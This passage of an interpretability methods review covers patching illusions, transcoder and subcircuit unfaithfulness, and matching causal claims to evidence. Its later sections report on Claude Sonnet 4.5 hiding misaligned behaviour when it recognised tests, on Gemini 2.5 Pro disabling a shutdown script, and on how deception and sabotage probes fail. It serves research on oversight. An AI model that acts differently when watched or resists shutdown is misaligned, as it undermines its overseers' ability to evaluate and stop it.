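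Amnesic probing for grammatical relations was complete but hardly selective, whereas removing only the first probe's direction is usually far from complete. Further probes would show which error has occurred. After the intervention, a new probe for the target should do no better than guessing, and probes for other properties should do as well as before. If the second check fails, the researcher can choose prompts on which the properties are unrelated. In the example, the researcher could use only questions about obscure subjects, fit the removal to those, and test whether it still changes the answers.

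### The subspace patching illusion

Patching along a direction is more precise than replacing a whole layer, but it can create an effect that no part of the direction has by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

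The input affects the output only through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ follows the input perfectly but has no connection to the output, while $h_2$ has a strong connection to the output but is always zero.

We can now patch values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5. Replacing $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Replacing $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1.

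Suppose we instead patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along $v$ by $4/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds that amount of $v$, which is (2, 2, 0), and produces (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as well as replacing $h_3$, although $v$ doesn't involve $h_3$. The difference along $v$ comes entirely from $h_1$, and the patch transfers half of it to $h_2$, which has never been active before. If we think of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as a layer and $h_3$ as the residual stream that bypasses it, replacing the whole layer gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

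This can happen in a feedforward layer of GPT-2 small, which turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction the model uses to track which of the two names came first in the Mary and John sentences. They used distributed alignment search, a method that optimises a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name on new sentences. A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

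| Patched | Feedforward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar, as expected if the network really uses the direction. Every direction there is connected to something, so they removed the part that does not affect the three name-copying heads. In the feedforward layer, replacing a single direction has a large effect, but replacing the entire layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. They even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

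They found the same pattern for facts in a larger GPT-2, where patching one direction could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They concluded that a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations will naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction can have a large disconnected part and still belong to a sound explanation.

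The main example is $h_3$ in the toy network. Part of its direction has no effect on the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 cancel out. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. $h_3$ therefore fails the test, although it is the only unit the network uses to produce the effect.

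This example is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because the 20% depends on using the shortened vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction $v$ also keeps its full effect when rescaled, and keeps 40% when it isn't, so removing the disconnected part can't identify the misleading direction in the toy network under either convention. Replacing the whole layer can identify it, provided we have already decided that $h_3$ lies outside the layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this division is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units makes $v$ look like the faithful direction.

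Wu and colleagues' objections to the real experiments are stronger. Patching the feedforward direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that a preference can shrink by half without changing a single answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several such components together could change the answer. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

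Both sides agree that the patches change the output, but they disagree about whether a route that only the patch activates belongs in an explanation of how the network works. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer could contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other, like neurons U and V. They think this is less likely, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare and because random weights also yield effective directions. More recent evidence of counterweights makes some cancellation more plausible than it was in 2023, but it mostly shows partial opposition between layers rather than near-perfect cancellation within one.

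It is a warning sign if patching a selected direction has a larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it. Patching the residual stream at the same point helps to separate the possible explanations, because at a given token everything from earlier layers has to pass through it. Another good test is to randomise the layer's weights and search for a direction again. If the search still succeeds, finding a direction in the trained layer is little evidence of what the layer has learned.

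### Effects that depend on the feature dictionary

With learned features, an intervention's result can also depend on which autoencoder the researcher used. According to Lin and Liu, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. They found that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one, and that features in the larger one could break down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

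Suppose a model gives an answer whenever the support for it exceeds 1. A small dictionary has one feature that contributes 2.2, and a larger dictionary splits this contribution between two features of 1.1 each. Silencing the single feature changes the answer, but silencing only one of the two doesn't, because the other still contributes more than 1. A researcher using the small dictionary would therefore report a cause, while one using the larger dictionary would report two correlates, even though they studied the same network on the same prompt.

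Subtracting a feature's contribution subtracts a definite vector from the residual stream, and the effect is real whichever dictionary the vector came from. Lin and Liu therefore go too far when they conclude that attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified if there is no uniquely correct dictionary. But the effect doesn't establish that the vector is a unit of the network's own computation.

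A dictionary also doesn't capture everything in the activations. The autoencoder in Tiwari and colleagues' main experiment had a normalised squared error of 0.21, so its features missed roughly a fifth of the variation in the activations. Ablating features leaves this remainder unchanged, though it may also affect the behaviour.

An ablation's effect can shrink or disappear when the researcher retrains the autoencoder with another size or random seed. The next step is to compare the vectors that the two ablations subtract, since features with similar labels can have quite different directions. If the new dictionary has split the feature, ablating the parts together should restore the effect. If the new dictionary lacks the feature, the researcher can still remove the original direction from the residual stream. If this reproduces the effect, the claim should name the direction, the layer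 and the dictionary it came from.

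## Simplified networks that match the output by another computation

The restricted model has so far been a regression, which is clearly different from the network it describes. Researchers also build simplified networks and study them in place of the original. If a simplified network matches the original's outputs by a different computation, explanations based on it will be wrong about the original.

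One simplified stand-in is a transcoder, a small network that takes the same input as a feedforward layer and predicts that layer's output. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it replaces the layer's computation instead of only describing activations that the model has already computed. Another stand-in is a subcircuit, which keeps some of the original network's neurons or connections and removes the rest.

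Fitting a simplified network resembles projection in that the network is fitted to the original's outputs under a sparsity limit. A transcoder is trained to minimise squared error plus a penalty on active features. The divergence is proportional to squared error when both predictive distributions are Gaussian with the same fixed variance.

The analogy with predictive projection is imperfect because a trained transcoder has no posterior. Its sparsity limit also applies to each input separately, so it can have many more features than the layer has neurons.

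A projection has to match only the final prediction, whereas a set of transcoders, one per layer, has to match the output of every layer, which makes it less likely to use a different computation from the original network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this with sorting a list. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that also have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. A transcoder can still compute a single layer's output differently from the layer itself, and Olah built an example of this.

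### A feature for one data point

The original network in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

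$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

This feature is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original network has no such neuron and handles the three ones separately. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would therefore wrongly conclude that the network had memorised $p$.

The sparsity penalty favors the extra feature because it is the only feature that needs to be active on $p$, where a faithful transcoder needs three. If every active feature adds the same amount to the penalty and $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the extra feature lowers the average penalty per input by $2r$ times the penalty's weight. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether such features form.

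The transcoder's outputs match the original's on $p$, but small changes to $p$ can show the difference between them. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, $b$ is 2, and only the new feature is active near $p$. On $p$, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is correct. If the first number rises to 1.1, the original's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because its one feature responds to the sum.

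The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, shows this difference. For those three numbers, the original's Jacobian at $p$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Olah added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, and the feature for $p$ disappeared. Computing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so he compared how the outputs of the original and the transcoder change under small random changes in the input, which gives the same penalty on average.

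Olah has several reservations about this fix. Some of the remaining features still pointed in slightly wrong directions. A transcoder might also get around the fix by using features that have large weights but are barely active, and so incur little penalty. In real models, superposition probably blurs the Jacobian, so a perfect match would include unwanted side effects. He calls the whole note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

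The example shows that a transcoder's computation can differ from the original's, but not how often this happens in language models, where the true units are usually unknown. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by training a small language model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. Each feedforward output is then a sum of eight known vectors.

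The transcoder had the same number of features and the same limit of eight, so it could in principle have copied the layer. Its normalised squared error was only 0.01, but the average cosine between each neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder vector was 0.709. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and an average cosine of 0.465. The average counts every neuron equally, so rarely active neurons, which hardly affect the error, may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, the transcoder reached an error of 1% without closely matching many of the neurons' output vectors.

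### Two steps that look like one

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer but can add to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such transcoders to diagram how a model arrives at an answer. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

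Shorter paths are easier to understand, but they can leave out real steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. The cross-layer diagram can't show this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works this way.

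*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the problem on a network with a known computation. The network evaluates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

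One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, two of the first four neurons have activation 1 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and write the final result directly. The other four detect that a pair is equal. The inputs therefore determine $i$ in one step in the transcoder, but in two steps in the original network.

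Intervening on $e$ shows the difference. With inputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, the activations of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If we set $e$ to 0 after the first layer, $i$ falls to 0 in the original network. The transcoder computes $i$ directly from the inputs, so $i$ stays at 1 as long as the second-layer features remain inactive.

The training objective encourages this shortcut, because an already active feature can write to more layers with only a small increase in the penalty. A common penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers has a concatenated length of √10, or about 3.2. Ten separate features with the same activation, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 10.

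The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with per-layer transcoders the contribution was spread fairly evenly over all layers.

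The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer diagram suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer diagram included general features for present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the model write "selling" instead. A similar intervention worked on an invented licence, which is fairly good evidence that the model has some general mechanism for verbs. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that mechanism for the memorised text. Different developers made the two Gemma transcoders, so some of the difference between the diagrams may come from how the transcoders were trained.

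One objection from readers was that a single layer can compute the whole Boolean expression, so a one-step account might be acceptable. The researchers replied that the account is supposed to explain how this particular network computes it, and this network takes two steps. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. That test would be useful, but passing it wouldn't show that the account describes how the network works, because two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

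A third reader had already tried, in transcoders for Qwen 3, a penalty that adds up the lengths for each layer separately, and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The experiment was informal, but it counts against the idea that the smaller penalty for joined vectors is the main cause.

### Several subcircuits for one behaviour

Several different subcircuits can produce the same outputs, so a subcircuit is not necessarily safer than a transcoder, even though all its parts come from the original network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* credits Méloux and colleagues (2025) with showing, in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

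A researcher who writes under the name unruly abstractions repeated the exercise with tiny networks trained to compute XOR, and tried to identify the right subcircuit. Several sets of neurons gave the correct answer on all four inputs, and each set could be wired in more than one way.

Tests with noise and with unusual inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not separate the two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44. In a network trained without noise, these tests did separate some candidates, but one candidate held up better under noise and another did better on unusual inputs.

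*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, from the same series, compares how the full network and each subcircuit respond when the same neuron is altered in both. Within the neuron's normal range, subcircuit 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than subcircuit 44. At extreme values, most subcircuits matched the full network, probably because the neurons' outputs level off there and hide any differences. Altering neurons outside the subcircuit had little effect at normal values, but at extreme values no subcircuit still matched the full network.

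The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swaps activations between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on tests of whether their own activations were sufficient and necessary for the answer, but the corresponding tests on the rest of the network favoured only subcircuit 34. All the leading wirings of subcircuit 34 scored the same, so even in a network this small, the tests identified a set of neurons but not the connections between them.

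Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, on sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two subcircuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always preferred the right name. They shared only 96 connections (4.1% of those in either), about twice the 46 expected by chance.

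Chen and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion than their claim that several such mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. When they removed the first subcircuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although 1,193 of the second subcircuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections it shares with the first matter a great deal, or the second subcircuit works only when the search has switched off other connections that interfere with it. In both cases, its perfect score in isolation doesn't show that the intact model uses it.

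Experiments that leave the rest of the model running avoid this difficulty. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* asks three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. It then replaces the activations of 12 neurons with the ones they have on a simpler question, whose answer is Simba. In most cases, the model switches to the simpler question's answer.

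Often only part of the group was needed to switch the answer. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the switch in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These counts are based on the models' scores for the two answers, not on generated text. They show that an answer can often be changed in more than one way, but not that the models have several complete mechanisms for producing it.

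### Good reconstruction and good replacement

"Matching the output" can mean two things when a simplified network stands in for a layer. Reconstruction measures how closely the network reproduces the layer's output, and replacement measures how well the whole model predicts the next token when the simplified network replaces the layer.

Suppose a layer's output varies in two independent directions. The first has a variance of 9 but does not affect later layers, while the second has a variance of 1 and does affect them. A simplified network that captures only the first direction reconstructs 90% of the variance but is useless as a replacement for the layer. The model's predictions would stay the same if the network captured only the second direction, even though it would reconstruct just 10% of the variance.

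*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, finds a mismatch of this kind in real models. Its method keeps only the most active neurons in each layer, around 50 per token, and passes their combined output through a trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, this matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs much better. The same pattern appeared in other models. The map was trained partly to reduce the divergence from the original's next-token probabilities, which probably gives the neurons an advantage over transcoders trained only for reconstruction. Still, the result shows that some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes little difference to the model's predictions.

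The study also compared Jacobians, as Olah proposed. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's was about 0.3. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this agreement, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. In a preliminary test of cross-layer transcoders, features that relied more on their connections to later layers resembled neurons less.

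These figures suggest that many transcoder features don't correspond to steps in the layer's own computation. But if superposition blurs the Jacobian, as Olah expects, even a good transcoder would score below 1. Jacobians also describe only the effects of very small changes, and the study did not test larger interventions.

### Making the same change in both networks

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that output match can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output. They say researchers judge cross-layer transcoders by output match, but Ameisen and colleagues use a stricter criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, which they define as how similarly the simplified network and the original respond to perturbations.

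They need the stricter criterion because of how they study individual prompts. When their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the feedforward layers, the top token matched the original model's on only half of a set of test prompts. So when they study a particular prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence about the mechanism.

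To measure faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both networks and compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, so the extra steps in their diagrams did not make them clearly more faithful on this measure.

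Many claims about a circuit concern only one link, for example that feature A activates feature B. Ameisen and colleagues tested such links by ablating features and measuring how later features changed. Over 20 prompts, the influence shown in the diagrams had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is encouraging, but they note that with their method, a direct effect of A on B is almost certain to appear. If the diagram shows that A activates B and B activates C, the informative test is whether changing A also changes C.

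What an intervention shows also depends on whether researchers measure its effect in the original model or in the simplified network. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers suppressed a transcoder feature for Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation could have failed the test. If the researchers had taken the answer from the transcoder's network instead, they would have learned only how that network works.

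## Matching the claim to the evidence

A researcher who has selected a small set of neurons can make at least five different claims about it. The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each claim. Most of the overstatements follow patterns that Joshi and colleagues list as common in published papers.

| Claim about the set | Least evidence | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| It detects the behaviour | It predicts the behaviour better than a simple baseline, on fresh prompts like those it will be used on | "The model encodes the behaviour in these neurons" |
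| It influences the behaviour | Altering the set changes the behaviour on fresh prompts more than altering comparable neurons does, and the output stays well formed | "These neurons control the behaviour" |
| The behaviour needs it | On prompts that normally produce the behaviour, removing the set stops it and removing comparable neurons doesn't | "These neurons are necessary", when removing them only made the behaviour rarer |
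| The behaviour arises only there | The behaviour needs the set, and a search for other sets that can produce it, including close substitutes, finds none | "The hallucination neurons", when nobody looked for others |
| It is the mechanism | A step-by-step account of how the set produces the behaviour predicts what happens when each step is altered in the original network, and does so better than rival accounts | "This is how the model does it", when a simplified network only matches the output |

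Evidence for one claim doesn't always support the others. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every prompt can't detect anything, yet silencing it may change the behaviour. A behaviour can also depend on a set of neurons without arising only in that set. If an early neuron acts only through a later one, silencing either stops the behaviour, so the behaviour depends on both.

Researchers often use patching to claim that a set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour, without having tested that. If copying the set's activations from another prompt produces the behaviour, the set is sufficient under those conditions, but as Joshi and colleagues point out, other routes may be sufficient too. To show that the set is necessary, the researcher has to remove it on prompts where the behaviour occurs without patching. Showing that the behaviour arises only there is harder still, because a failed search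 for alternatives rules out only the ones it covered. A defensible claim states which alternatives were ruled out, for example "no other set of up to 20 neurons in this layer".

### What the evidence cannot tell apart

Joshi and colleagues want a causal claim to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the kind of change the claim is about. The equivalence class contains all the explanations we can't distinguish using the available evidence. They illustrate equivalence classes with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't identify the magnetised one by looking at the filings or weighing them, but we can by using a magnet.

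The example of a model refusing harmful requests shows how these three things differ across Pearl's levels. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ the model's response, either refusal or compliance.

At the level of association, the researcher estimates the difference between $p(y \mid h)$ and $p(y)$, which is how much knowing the activations $h$ changes the probability of refusal $y$. Because the researcher alters nothing in the model, the result is consistent with both a layer that computes refusal and one that only correlates with it.

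In an intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the usual refusal rate. If the rate changes, the activations can affect refusal rather than only correlate with it, but the result is also consistent with models that normally refuse through a different mechanism.

The counterfactual level concerns a single successful jailbreak $x_0$ (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals). The estimand is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$, the response the model would have given to $x_0$ with the altered activations. If that response is a refusal, the researcher can claim that this change would have stopped this jailbreak, but another jailbreak may work by affecting other activations.

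Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording of about 53% of the claims could imply a higher level than the method supports. This figure is uncertain because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding. When seven models coded the same claims from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

The figure also depends on how a few verbs are defined. The coding rules classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors classifies "X encodes Y" as an association. By the checklist's definition, using the word in a probing paper isn't an overstatement. Joshi and colleagues say that the study shows a lack of shared vocabulary and shouldn't be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

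### Stating the assumptions

Even a precisely worded causal claim leaves its assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to answer the causal question. Patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and a large effect can't confirm this. Lin and Liu criticize papers for reporting large effects, or other measures of success, as if these made the assumptions unnecessary.

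One study examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Five treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim without separating the measure from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two separated them, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

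A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers gave a measure of success in place of the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

Both audits are weak evidence about the field. In the smaller audit, Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. In the larger audit, the coders had only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. An abstract would rarely show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of 0 out of 30 adds little to the earlier 0 out of 10. The coders also agreed on the disclosure of assumptions in only 57% of cases. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and say that their proposal doesn't depend on how common the problem is.

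They propose that a paper should:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

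Lin and Liu admit that such sections could become boilerplate. The content also matters more than having a named section, and the six papers with partial discussions may have covered some of what a reader needs. The third and fourth requirements are still useful for selected neurons, because researchers can often test the assumptions most likely to fail, such as the absence of backups.

### When prediction is enough

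Some researchers think their field has worried too much about completely explaining networks. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer them. The team now judges methods by how useful they are on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a larger safety goal.

The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) opens with a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises tests, but they did intervene on its activations, so the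 example doesn't support doing without causal evidence.

Monitoring is a better example of a task for which prediction alone can be enough. A monitor can use correlates to detect that a model is about to misbehave or that a user is asking for something harmful. In the six-neuron example, the best single neuron for a monitor is B, which has no effect on the output. Joshi and colleagues' framework partly supports this. They note that a yes-or-no classifier needs much less certainty about the underlying features than editing a single fact does, because many different mixtures of the same features separate the two classes equally well.

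Probes also need little extra compute, because they reuse activations the model has already produced. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed monitors that Google now uses on Gemini. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests monitors that look for sabotage by AI agents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent caught more of the bad steps than a separate language model did.

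This works as long as the activations and the behaviour are related in the same way in deployment as in the data used for selection. Suppose that on new prompts the variance of B's noise rises from 0.01 to 4, while the five A neurons behave as before. The fitted prediction, 0.99 times B, then has an error variance of 4.1. The output has a variance of 1.2, so always guessing its average would do better. A regression on all five causes would still predict the output perfectly.

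Using one real cause instead of B wouldn't solve the problem. The coefficient of 0.6 on A1 depends on the other four A neurons rising and falling with it. If the five became independent and kept their variance of 2, the prediction from A1 would have an error variance of 0.64, which is more than the output's own variance of 0.4. To stay reliable through both changes, a monitor needs to include enough of the causes, with coefficients close to their actual effects.

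Real probes also fail when conditions change. A simple linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. The probe averaged its score over all tokens, so a short attack had little effect on the score of a long prompt. A probe that instead used the score of the highest-scoring stretch of text missed only 3% of the attacks in very long prompts, and this required no training on long prompts or causal analysis. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for the language-model classifier. Attackers have a reason to look for prompts unlike those used to build the monitor, so engineers can't assume that new attacks will resemble those prompts.

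Deception is an even harder case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier probes with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out examples of strategic deception. It also cites a study in which a probe fell to 0.261, so that its ranking was mostly backwards, after the model had further training that didn't target the probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) attributes such failures on new kinds of data to probes learning spurious correlations.

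Causal knowledge may improve prediction on unfamiliar data. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a model's answers would be correct. Methods based on features with a known causal role did well on familiar data, and on unfamiliar data they outperformed methods that ignored causal roles. Features that are merely easy to interpret don't seem to bring the same benefit. The DeepMind team had expected probes on sparse-autoencoder features to generalise better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't.

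Joshi and colleagues argue, against the pragmatic approach, that success on a proxy task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out internal explanations consistent with passing the proxy but failing at the real goal. This requirement is too strict for a monitor that engineers can test on the traffic it will handle, but it is fair when they can't run such a test, for example because the monitor is meant for future models. The DeepMind team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

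Prediction is also not enough when someone plans to change the model. A developer who removes neuron B to prevent a behaviour will leave the behaviour unchanged and lose a good way to monitor it.

Explaining a particular action also requires knowing its causes. In a companion essay, Google DeepMind's team asks whether a model that put a security flaw into monitoring code was scheming or merely confused. A probe that predicts such flaws can't settle this, since it might respond to either. In an easier case, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished its task. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, which gave them causal evidence without changing any activations directly.

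### Using the selection to plan an intervention

The statisticians who developed projection suggest a modest use for it in causal research. McLatchie and colleagues analyse data on 395 Portuguese students, with 30 predictors of their grades, such as family background and alcohol consumption. Nobody assigned these factors at random, so causal conclusions are difficult, but McLatchie and colleagues say learning which predictors matter can help researchers design a later intervention study.

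The same approach suits networks, where the later study is much easier to run. But the candidates should include more than the selected neurons, because a projection leaves out close substitutes. In the six-neuron example, a researcher who tested only B would find no causes. All five causes correlate with B at about 0.7, so adding B's correlates to the candidates would include them.

Using a projection to choose which neurons to test can greatly reduce the number of runs. Suppose a projection over Gemma 3 4B selects 20 neurons, and the researcher adds the ten closest correlates of each. Silencing these 220 neurons one at a time on 500 prompts takes 110,000 runs, compared with about 174 million for all 348,160 neurons. The researcher should then silence groups of neurons, since other neurons can compensate when only one is silenced. This plan will still miss causes that don't correlate with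 any selected neuron, so a null result applies only to the candidates tested.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

The sentence "Nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B cause hallucination" would overstate the experimental results of Cavus and colleagues. The intervention results are too weak for the word "cause", and "hallucination" is too broad for a set of neurons chosen and tested on trivia questions. "Nine neurons" also suggests that these particular neurons are special, although most neurons selected in this way had close substitutes.

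The strongest claim the evidence supports is that, in Gemma 3 4B, the activity of nine neurons helps predict whether an answer to a trivia question is false, but that other neurons could probably replace most of them and that silencing all nine did not make the model more accurate.
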